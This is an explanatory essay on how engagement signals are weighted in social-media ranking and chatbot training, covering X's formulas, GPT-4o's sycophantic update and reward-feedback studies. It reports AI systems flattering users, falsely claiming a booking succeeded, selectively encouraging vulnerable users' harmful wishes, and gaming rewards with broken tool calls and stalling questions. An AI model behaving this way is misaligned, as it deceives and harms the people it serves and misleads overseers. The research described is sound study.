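The two kinds of reply supply 89 per cent of the positive score, although a like is several times as likely as both kinds combined. A 1 in 2,500 chance of a report cancels almost half of that score. The ranking therefore depends heavily on how well the model predicts very rare events, and a tweet that starts an argument without drawing reports will rank well.

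In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan considered the formula the most important part of the release and noted that it wasn't in the code. Twitter changed the weights too often to keep them there, so it had to publish them separately. It withheld the trained models and the data, which would have exposed users' private behaviour, so nobody outside could work out why a particular tweet reached someone. The code did show that Twitter multiplied the scores of tweets from paying subscribers by between two and four. Doubling a score doesn't double the audience, though, because the effect depends on which other tweets are competing and how people react to what they see.

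X, formerly Twitter, released a new system in January 2026 that relies on a version of Grok, its sister company's language model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* notes that the weights and the training data appeared to be missing. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, argued that any political bias would now be inside the trained model, where readers of the code can't see it.

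In its May update, X (2026) listed 15 predicted actions and explained that the final score is their weighted sum, with negative weights for blocking, muting and reporting, but it didn't give the values of the weights. The list includes "dwell", or time spent on a post. In 2023, Narayanan had welcomed the apparent absence of such a term, because people can't help staring at content they would never choose to share. X also announced that it had removed every hand-engineered feature, though the weights still have to be set. Aras, in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, found that a central part of the May code wouldn't compile, because it referred 18 times to a module that X hadn't released.

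Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in July to publish the platform's whole codebase, though Hutchinson (2026) noted in *Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase* that earlier offers of transparency had fallen short. Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* that on 13 August X released the working weights and the code that filters posts. According to the article's Russian headline, copying a post's link counts 40 times as much as liking it. PCWPlus reports in *Most már megnézheted, hogy az X algoritmusa visszafogta-e a posztjaidat* that X was also introducing a tool to tell users whether its systems had limited the visibility of their posts.

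The August release makes X much more open about its weights than Facebook was. But the 40-to-1 ratio doesn't show how much copied links affect the ranking, because that effect also depends on how often people copy them. The weights also don't show why X chose them or what happened to users when X changed them.

### Do people want what an engagement formula selects?

Outsiders can study the effects of a ranking formula without knowing its weights. For *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and answered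 questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

The table gives differences between the engagement ranking and the newest-first one, in standard deviations of the newest-first results.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or allies | – | +0.24 |
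| Reader's view of the opposing side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the engagement ranking's tweets overall, but they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without it. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the platform.

The design controls for the accounts people chose to follow, which many earlier studies didn't. But it compares two whole feeds, so it can't show how much of the anger came from the weight on replies. The data also predate Twitter's published weights by a month. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and answering questions about 20 tweets isn't much like scrolling.

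Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by whether the person said they wanted to see them, and kept the top ten. These tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile than those chosen by the engagement ranking. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and readers saw fewer tweets from their opponents. Ranking by what people say they want can therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility without increasing exposure to the reader's own side, which suggests that the trade-off is partly avoidable. They also had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so there may have been few civil tweets from opponents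 to show.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence about replies. The researchers asked 715 American X users in autumn 2024 about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to identify the values expressed in posts. The values in posts available from accounts that users followed correlated moderately with the users' own values (0.30 on average), but the values that X's ranking promoted correlated negatively with them (−0.15). The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

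Users mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. This tendency was very weak in Republicans' replies and slightly reversed in Democrats', presumably because people reply to posts they object to. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of engagement, but with the 2023 weights they would supply between half and two thirds of the points from likes, reposts and replies, depending on the mix of likes and reposts. The study is observational and rests on 961 actions by 149 people, of which probably only a few dozen were replies.

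### Experiments on the feed, and YouTube's surveys

Randomised experiments would be better evidence, and researchers outside the platforms have found ways to run them. In one that Milli and colleagues describe, Piccardi and colleagues moved posts with high partisan hostility further down people's Twitter feeds. In effect, this adds a new signal with a negative weight without changing the other weights. It didn't reduce how often people liked or shared posts, which is consistent with what Facebook found when it stopped counting "angry" reactions.

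Other experiments have switched the whole ranking on or off. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned American users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching the algorithm on increased engagement and moved some political opinions in a conservative direction, and switching it off didn't move them back. An earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram, by Guess and colleagues, found no significant effect on hostility between parties within three months. Neither experiment isolates a single weight or captures the effect that the Polish and Spanish parties described. Politicians choose what to post with everyone's feed in mind, so changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers won't change what politicians post.

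YouTube's recommendations at first favoured videos that people clicked on, which rewarded misleading titles, so in 2012 the company switched to watch time. Views immediately fell by about 20 per cent, according to a 2021 account by Cristos Goodrow, one of its engineering executives. Because people can watch something for a long time and regret it, YouTube also began asking viewers to rate videos out of five stars, and it counts watch time as "valued" only if the video gets four or five. Most people never answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given.

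Many platforms now do something similar. Milli and colleagues cite a workshop of 18 experts from seven large platforms, who agreed that factoring surveys about individual posts into the ranking can improve retention. The experts were describing their own companies' products, but had access to experiments that outsiders haven't seen. Engagement still dominates these rankings, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks.

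## What happened when chatbots were trained on users' reactions?

Social platforms use predicted reactions to choose among posts that people have already written, whereas training a chatbot partly on users' reactions changes what it writes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that had been trained with a new reward based on users' ratings. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

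### How OpenAI came to release a flattering model

OpenAI began as a research organisation, and some of its staff saw no reason to care how many people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT in 2025, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that it was controversial when the company hired an audience measurement firm in early 2023 to track hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use of the chatbot. Their New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI later bought the measurement firm, and by April 2025 the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

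The April update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an extra reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. The ratings seem the most likely cause because users sometimes prefer to be agreed with, but memory may also have contributed, since OpenAI has seen it make sycophancy worse in some cases.

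Engineers built many slightly different versions of the update, kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and ran an A/B test on some of ChatGPT's users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that a version known as HH stood out because users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

HH then had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a model and judge how it behaves. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told the Times that HH had felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going, and it praised users in exaggerated language. Accounts differ on how clearly the team described the problem. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing. Three employees told the Times that the team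 had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The accounts could both be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. The difference matters because managers can overrule vague unease about tone more easily than a specific warning about flattery.

OpenAI's release process didn't include a test for sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Managers therefore had to weigh good A/B results against a few people's impressions, and they went with the A/B results. The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day.

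Complaints started immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. In one of the more serious reports, included in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about a day.

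The A/B test gave no warning partly because thumbs ratings were among its measures, as they had been in training. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, training will produce more of it and the test will count it as an improvement. It's also possible that most users still liked HH after the release. The complaints came from the most vocal users, who aren't a random sample, and OpenAI hasn't published the ratings from that weekend.

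In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That may help, depending on how OpenAI measures satisfaction. But HH had also done better on daily return, which covers a longer period than a thumbs-up. Waiting longer to see whether people come back wouldn't necessarily have counted against HH, because people may keep returning to a chatbot that flatters them.

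### What OpenAI did next

GG, the version that OpenAI went back to, had come out in late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic and annoying, and GG was one of them. OpenAI stayed with GG to keep its gains in maths, science and coding. In March, Altman and other executives had also begun receiving emails from people who thought that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing the mysteries of the universe. The reward that OpenAI added in April therefore can't explain all of GPT-4o's sycophancy.

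The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. HH was available for only a few days, so it is unlikely to account for most of these cases. The cases also can't show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had separately followed 981 people who used ChatGPT daily for a month, and found that the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Unhappy people may use chatbots more, but the finding is still a good reason not to treat extra use as proof that a chatbot is helping.

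In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, and OpenAI (2026) explains that some of them preferred it and wanted more time to move their work to another model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. These customers had used both models, so their preference was more than a reaction to a single pleasant answer, but it doesn't show whether GPT-4o was good for them.

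By October 2025 Turley was telling staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

In December, under pressure from Google, Altman declared a "code red" and told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025), in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, explain that these signals include one-click feedback from users, rather than professional evaluations. They report that relying on such feedback had greatly increased the number of daily users, and that Altman thought OpenAI had dealt with the worst side effects. Someone who worked on the model called the increase "a 'wow' bump". The source is anonymous and the article attaches no figure to the description,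 but it fits HH's success in the A/B test. OpenAI had a strong commercial reason to return to user feedback, even though relying on it had embarrassed the company in April.

### Meta's experiment with hearts

OpenAI hasn't said what weight it gave to thumbs ratings or how the model's behaviour changed with that weight. The best source on how this kind of weight affects behaviour is a Meta experiment by Han and colleagues, who trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to predicted heart reactions.

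Each version gave helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and safety a weight of 0.3. Reward models trained on expert annotators' judgements scored both. Another reward model estimated the probability that a user would leave a heart. Hearts are so rare that a model that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but useless. The researchers therefore built a training set of a million examples in which 10 per cent had hearts.

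They then assigned users at random to the three versions and collected at least a million prompts for each.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Hearts from users, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

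The aggressive version received about 1,280 hearts per million messages, compared with 1,000 for the baseline. Its answers were bubblier and had more exclamation marks, but they weren't longer. The largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where hearts were already most common.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4 per cent for the moderate version and 16 per cent for the aggressive one. These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward model trained on choices between two responses has an arbitrary zero. Adding 10 to every score would reduce the 16 per cent fall to about 2 per cent. The differences in score are more informative. By the formula for side-by-side choices, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 points means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 56 per cent of the time. For the moderate version's gap of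 0.07 points, the figure is 52 per cent. That is a modest loss, but the researchers' summary that training maintained helpfulness and safety is still generous.

The most conspicuous side effect was that the chatbot began saying goodbye to users who weren't leaving. Because hearts often accompany a friendly parting, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get one in the training data. A contented user who was about to leave would produce both the goodbye and the heart, so the goodbye itself probably didn't cause most of the hearts. But the reward model learned only the correlation, so it gave farewells high scores, and the policy learned to produce them. In one example, a user greets the chatbot, and it answers that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, the aggressive version repeatedly says goodbye to someone who is typing gibberish.

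The way Meta combined the rewards may have made this easier. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, and the heart model's prompts came from real use. Responses to those prompts apparently received no helpfulness score that could have penalised a pointless goodbye. The weights controlled how much each objective influenced training overall, but did not necessarily balance the objectives within a single response.

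However, farewells explain only a small part of the rise in hearts. The aggressive version said "bye" in about 2.1 per cent more of its messages than the baseline did. If each extra farewell earned twice the average number of hearts, the total would rise by about 2 per cent, but it rose by 28 per cent. The warmer tone probably explains much more. A developer who removed every unnecessary goodbye would therefore still have a considerably changed model, and the remaining changes would be harder to spot.

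HH and Meta's models erred in opposite directions. HH tended to prolong conversations too much, while both of Meta's heart-trained versions tended to end them and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. This is plausibly because people rate an answer with a thumb at any point but often save a heart for the end. Training on positive reactions that seem interchangeable can therefore produce quite different habits in a model.

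The gains in the live test are also uncertain. Han and colleagues give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive version's gain, and 0.7 to 19 per cent for the moderate version's. They treat every prompt as independent, but a few enthusiastic users can leave many hearts each, so the real uncertainty is larger and the moderate version may have gained almost nothing.

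The researchers also don't report whether the new versions affected retention, even though retention was part of the reason for choosing hearts. Their earlier analysis suggests that the extra hearts would make little difference. In that analysis, a rate of hearts 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of staying, but the aggressive version raised the rate by only 0.028 percentage points. If the two analyses measure the rate in the same way, and if hearts cause people to stay, that increase would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 per cent. The change in tone could have affected retention much more, in either direction, but this can't be measured by counting hearts.

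Hearts are also a weak measure of accuracy. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and that it sometimes penalised the chatbot for rightly refusing a request. They tried filtering such cases out of the training data, with little success, and relied on the safety reward to compensate.

### Simulated users and the vulnerable 2 per cent

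Averages over a million prompts can hide what happens to a small group of people. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied this problem by training chatbots on feedback from simulated users, because deploying a manipulative chatbot to real people would be unethical. They started with a small, safety-trained Llama model that behaved well in almost all of their scenarios. Another language model played the users and rated the responses. They trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

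Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to ask whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In scenarios resembling therapy, it learned to encourage drug use, theft and violence when users wanted permission for them. It also came to agree strongly with extreme political opinions.

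In these first experiments every user rewarded the bad behaviour, which is particularly unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore ran the therapy scenario again with mostly sensible users, who gave good ratings to good advice. A minority, described as gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, rewarded it for supporting harmful wishes. Even when this minority was 2 per cent of users, the chatbot learned to identify them and encourage their harmful wishes, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

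It's easy to see why training would favour this. The ratings in this table are invented:

| What the chatbot does | Thumbs-up rate, vulnerable users (2%) | Thumbs-up rate, other users (98%) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone good advice | 20% | 60% | 59.2% |
| Encourages everyone's harmful wishes | 90% | 10% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only the vulnerable | 90% | 60% | 60.6% |

A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart gets the highest score by treating them differently. A developer who saw only the last column would see a small, welcome improvement.

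Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety data into the training, which had little effect even when it made up 75 per cent of the data. They also had a stronger model veto conversations that looked harmful, so that the chatbot couldn't learn from them. The vetoes often reduced the harm, but in the booking scenario the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead steered users away from booking at all, which is harder for a judge to recognise as a problem.

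Standard tests didn't reliably detect the damage. The trained chatbots often scored about the same as the original on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity, and when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable, their scores didn't differ. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores but didn't make the therapy chatbot much less harmful. The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to reason in private before answering, and it almost always justified the harmful advice as for the user's own good.

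A simulation can't establish whether real users would produce the same result. Williams and colleagues wrote the rules for the simulated ratings, and they admit that these aren't representative. They reply that their argument requires only a small minority of people to rate this way, which is hard to dispute. But the chatbot must also be able to recognise those people. In the experiments, it read a short description of each user's character. The exact wording didn't matter, and the effect persisted when the description didn't mention gullibility, but a real chatbot has to infer users' character from what they reveal. ChatGPT's memory could make that easier.

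The conversations were also only one or two turns long. When the researchers tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and the harm didn't increase. The chatbot's only reward was the simulated rating, whereas OpenAI and Meta also rewarded other qualities. A good helpfulness reward might have stopped the chatbot from encouraging theft, but this is uncertain because the safety data had only a weak effect. The experiments are best read as evidence that targeting can arise unintentionally, not as a measure of how often it happens in real products.

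### Conversations that users like and may regret

*Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's study of its own users, used an automated tool to examine 1.5 million real conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk of distorting a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe form, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Rates were much higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

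Some examples resemble the GPT-4o complaints, with Claude emphatically confirming people's theories that others were persecuting them. Others involve no flattery. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner, and Claude wrote complete messages for them, with emojis and advice on when to press send. Some users sent these messages and later regretted it, using phrases such as "it wasn't me".

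The higher thumbs-up rate for such conversations, mentioned earlier, is the pattern that would make thumbs ratings dangerous as a reward, but it doesn't prove that users like being misled. "Potential" means that a conversation could have had a bad effect, and someone who asks for a complete message and gets one has an ordinary reason to be pleased. The researchers acknowledge that people may have a robust wish to defer to an AI.

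The researchers also tested whether a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers would reliably discourage disempowerment. It didn't. When given alternative responses to a set of artificial prompts, it sometimes rated the more disempowering one higher. OpenAI says that GPT-4o's primary reward had been restraining sycophancy until other signals weakened it, but a developer can't assume that its own primary reward restrains such behaviour.

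These conversations are also rare enough to escape notice. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand is severely distorting, and that such conversations get a thumbs-up 10 percentage points more often than others. If a new model doubled their number, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by only 0.01 percentage points. The A/B test would not detect the change, even though a service with hundreds of millions of users would now host twice as many of these conversations.

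### Longer chats and code that stays

Some companies train on what people do after a response instead of asking what they think of it. Chai Research trained a reward model to predict whether users would keep talking, and used it to pick its chatbots' replies. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new users, the company reported that this made conversations up to 70 per cent longer and increased retention by more than 30 per cent. So on an entertainment service, at least, whether users keep talking, which is known within minutes, can stand in for retention, which takes weeks to measure. But both measure how much people use the product, so their agreement can't show that users were glad of the extra time. The same reward could work badly on other products. Google's developers, for example, talked longest to their coding assistant when they were unhappy.

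Whether a programmer keeps an edit looks like a better signal, because bad code tends to cause trouble. Cursor turns such behaviour into rewards for its agent Composer. According to Daily Dose of DS, it tests each new version before release to catch anything that has got worse.

daily.dev's summary of Cursor's report describes two ways Composer still learned to game the rewards. It issued broken tool calls (malformed instructions to the programs that read and edit files) because this let it avoid negative rewards. It also put off edits by asking unnecessary questions. Both behaviours leave the programmer with no edit to reject.

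Cursor's autocomplete tool is also rewarded, by design, for staying silent when a suggestion is unlikely to be accepted. That is fine for autocomplete, but an agent asked to fix a bug fails if it does nothing. Avoiding difficult edits can also raise the share of an agent's edits that persist, because the edits it still makes are easier. A rise in persistence is therefore an improvement only if the agent still attempts the difficult edits.

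Rewards that don't involve users have similar problems. In one kind of exercise for Composer 2.5, an AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, the model has to rebuild it, and the program's tests supply the reward. Cursor found that training on such tasks at large scale can lead to unexpected reward hacking. Unlike users' taste for flattery, though, a faulty test can be inspected and repaired by engineers.

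Usage data can also enter training through statistics about a whole population. Nie and colleagues said that Meta couldn't train directly on engagement because engagement is an aggregate. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, describes a partial solution called reward linearization. Each response gets a reward that serves as a proxy for its effect on the aggregate. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 edits persist. One more edit that persists raises the share by about 0.04 percentage points, and one more that doesn't lowers it by about 0.06. A developer could therefore give a reward of +0.4 for each edit that persists and −0.6 for each one that doesn't. This works well for a statistic built from separate responses, but less well for next month's retention, because nobody knows which of a user's hundreds of conversations brought them back.

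### Wrong weights, a bad signal or missing tests?

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's teams examined HH and concluded that its training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. On this reading, the thumbs signal was useful, but OpenAI relied on it too heavily.

Meta's results support this only in part. Han and colleagues saw obvious reward hacking at a weight of 0.3 and none at 0.1, which suggests that a smaller weight is safer. But the side effects didn't all shrink in proportion. The moderate version had about a third of the aggressive version's gain in hearts and just over a quarter of its loss in helpfulness, but three fifths of its increase in farewells and the same increase in safety violations. Some of these differences may be noise. Still, the moderate version seems to have changed in the same direction as the aggressive one, so a weight low enough to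 prevent obvious reward hacking may still be too high.

The rival view is that the signal itself was bad. Anthropic's finding about thumbs-ups supports this, as does the heart model's inability to recognise false statements. If people consistently reward agreement, collecting more ratings will only teach the model their bias more precisely. Ratings are still useful, however. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, and developers need to hear about wrong answers. The problem arises in conversations where the answer has affected the judgement of the person rating it. A programmer whose code crashes finds out that the answer was bad, but someone wrongly told that their theory is brilliant may not find out for months.

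OpenAI also lacked a test for sycophancy, which is probably the best explanation of why it released HH, but doesn't explain why training produced HH. A test might not have been enough to prevent the release. Williams and colleagues found that existing sycophancy benchmarks missed chatbots that misbehaved with only a few users. OpenAI also overruled a warning from its own testers, so a poor score on a sycophancy test would have helped only if managers had given it more weight than the A/B results. The company has since promised to block releases over such concerns.

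Most of the evidence fits the explanation that users' ratings had a predictable bias towards agreement, the weights determined how far that bias spread, and the A/B test couldn't detect it because it shared the bias. But GG was sycophantic a month before OpenAI added the new reward, so something else in GPT-4o's training must also have encouraged sycophancy. OpenAI could separate these causes by retraining the April update without the thumbs signal and with it at several weights, then measuring the sycophancy of each version. Its published explanation, which it described as an early assessment, includes no such comparison.

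## How should the weights be chosen?

OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Before choosing the weights, a developer has to decide whether they should give people more of what they choose, more of what they say they want when they stop to think, or more of whatever leaves them better off a month later. A flattering chatbot can do well by one of these standards and badly by another.

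### What people choose and what they want

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares people on social media to a party guest who has just emptied a bowl of crisps. The host could conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that somebody will take it away.

Their model splits a user into an impulsive self, which only wants the next item, and a reflective self, which compares staying with whatever else the user could be doing. Each item is worth v on average while the user is still interested, and W is the value of the time it takes up. After each item there is a probability q that the interest lasts. Once the interest has gone, impulse carries the user on to another item with probability p, which measures the content's "moreishness". On average:

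items viewed = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

Suppose v is 3 and W is 1, and a company tries two changes to its feed.

| Version | q | p | Items viewed | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Interest lasts longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| Content is more moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 |

Both changes double session length, but one doubles the session's value to the user and the other halves it. A company that looked only at session length couldn't tell the changes apart. If it kept making the content more moreish, the average session would grow to 15 items, at which point a visit would be worth nothing to the user. Beyond that, the user's reflective self would choose not to visit, so usage would rise steadily and then collapse.

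Longer sessions can be worse for reasons other than moreishness. A series of long instructional videos may hold people's attention because it takes hours to explain what a short video could. A chatbot that spreads an answer over five turns has the same fault.

Designers shouldn't necessarily remove all moreish content, though, because some of it is worth having if it is also more enjoyable. For example, if v rises from 3 towards 4 as p rises from 0 towards 1, the user does best with p at about 0.55.

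Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the user's actual ones, which could be called paternalistic. A person who asks for documentaries and then watches sitcoms may be describing who they would like to be, and they may be right to prefer the sitcom after a long day. But that doesn't mean behaviour should always override what people say they want.

A company that ranks by clicks favours users' impulses over their considered preferences whenever the two conflict, so it isn't neutral. The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company decides what users ought to want, and much weaker when users set the goal. Some platforms, for example, let people add break reminders to their feeds. If more people switch these on as the company optimises for engagement, that is good evidence that they don't want to spend the extra time there.

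### Dividing value by noise

The signals that track value best may also be the hardest to predict, so choosing weights can be difficult even for a designer who knows what users value. Milli, Pierson and Garg model a feed with two items, one of which the user values more. The platform predicts how likely the user is to take each action on each item, multiplies the predictions by weights and adds them up. A signal's value-faithfulness is how much more often the action occurs on the item the user values more. The signal's variance measures the error in the predictions, which tends to be larger when the platform has less data.

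If the errors in different signals are independent, the weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to:

value-faithfulness ÷ variance

Raising a signal's weight widens the expected gap between the two items, but it also adds noise. The best weights balance these two effects for every signal. In matrix form, they are w* ∝ Σ⁻¹VF, where VF lists the signals' value-faithfulness and Σ contains their variances.

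Suppose users are 20 percentage points more likely to click on the better item and 50 points more likely to share it. The variance is 0.01 for predicted clicks and 0.05 for predicted shares. Dividing gives 20 for clicks and 10 for shares, so clicks should get two thirds of the weight even though shares are more faithful to value. With normally distributed errors, the results are:

| Weighting | Clicks | Shares | Better item comes first |
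|---|---|---|---|
| Value-faithfulness ÷ variance | 0.67 | 0.33 | 98.3% |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.50 | 97.8% |
| Value-faithfulness alone | 0.29 | 0.71 | 96.4% |
| Shares only | 0 | 1 | 94.3% |
| Clicks only | 1 | 0 | 92.1% |

Ignoring variance raises the error rate from 1.7 to 3.6 per cent. But equal weights do almost as well as the best ones, so in this example using both signals matters more than getting the weights exactly right.

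Combining the two predictions helps less when their errors are correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, the best weights become 0.43 and 0.57, and the combined prediction ranks the better item first 94.5 per cent of the time. Shares alone do so 94.3 per cent of the time, so including clicks adds only 0.2 percentage points.

The model also lets producers, the people who make the items, try to game the signals. Two rival producers find each signal equally hard to game, so they put in the same effort and cancel each other out. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easy a signal is to game. Producers would prefer weights on signals that are hard to game, because they would waste less effort.

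This result depends on assumptions that often fail. An unscrupulous publisher may find outrage easier to produce than its rivals do, and then the effort doesn't cancel out. Effort can also improve the content, as when a writer checks facts in the hope of being recommended, and Milli, Pierson and Garg acknowledge that their result wouldn't hold in that case. The assumption of rivals is especially unsuitable for training a chatbot, because a single policy produces all the responses and training moves it towards whichever signal is easiest to raise. A developer should therefore give an easily gamed signal less weight than the formula does, but can't use the formula to work out how much less.

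### The test on Facebook links

Milli, Pierson and Garg tried the formula on a dataset of about 70 million links shared on Facebook. For each month of 2017, they kept only links with at least 100,000 views, which accounted for 90 per cent of all link views. They estimated weights for six reactions from one month's data and used them to rank the next month's links.

To measure value, the researchers counted a "love" reaction as one unit and valued every other reaction by its correlation with "love". The formula put the most weight on "love" and "wow", while weights based on value-faithfulness alone favoured "love" and "like". The links the formula ranked highest had more total value than those chosen by value-faithfulness alone or by Facebook's weights at the time. They also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

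The gain in value shows that allowing for noise helps to predict a total based on "love", but it doesn't show that readers were better off. People may value a report about a corrupt official or a flood without loving it, and this measure would tend to rank such reports lower. Popular links also attract more of every reaction, so part of each correlation with "love" may reflect popularity.

The results on misinformation and site quality are more persuasive, because fact-checkers and other experts made those judgements independently of the reactions. But no users saw the new rankings, so the test can't show how readers or publishers would have responded. The reaction rates also came from the same month as the links being ranked, whereas a working system would have to predict them, which would make the task harder.

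### Reading every signal through an anchor

The "love" reaction served as an anchor signal. The designer assumes how an anchor signal relates to value, then uses it to interpret the other signals. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, had developed this idea more fully at Twitter, using three days of data on notifications sent to millions of users. Each notification recommended a tweet, and users could press "See less often" if they didn't like it.

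The method treats value as a hidden fact about each notification: either the user valued it or not. The designer draws a network showing which actions can affect which others, since a user has to open a tweet before replying to it, for example. The designer then picks the anchor. At Twitter this was "See less often", and the researchers assumed that nobody presses it on a tweet they value. The calculation relies on three assumptions about the anchor:

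- Whatever else the user has done, pressing the anchor is still evidence about value.
- Pressing the anchor doesn't affect the user's other recorded actions.
- Once the user has pressed the anchor, the actions that led up to it reveal nothing more about value.

The anchor can be used to estimate how likely a user is to value a tweet, given another signal such as a reply. Suppose users value half of the tweets in their notifications, press "See less often" (the anchor) on 2 per cent of all these tweets, and never press it on one they value. They must then press it on 4 per cent of the tweets they don't value. Suppose they also press it on only 0.4 per cent of the tweets they reply to, a tenth of that rate. If replying has no effect of its own on whether they press the anchor, they don't value about a tenth of the tweets they reply to. There is therefore about a 90 per cent chance that a user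 values a tweet they reply to.

Starting from 50 per cent, the full Twitter model estimated the probability of value at 65 per cent after a click, 77 per cent after watching a video, 84 per cent after following a link and 93 per cent after a reply. Retweets ranked higher than replies, and nobody had to set a weight for any of these actions.

The model can also account for combinations that a weighted sum can't. The probability was 91 per cent if a user opened a notification from their phone's home screen and then spent a long time in the app, but 64 per cent if they were already in the app when they clicked, presumably because they would have spent the time there anyway.

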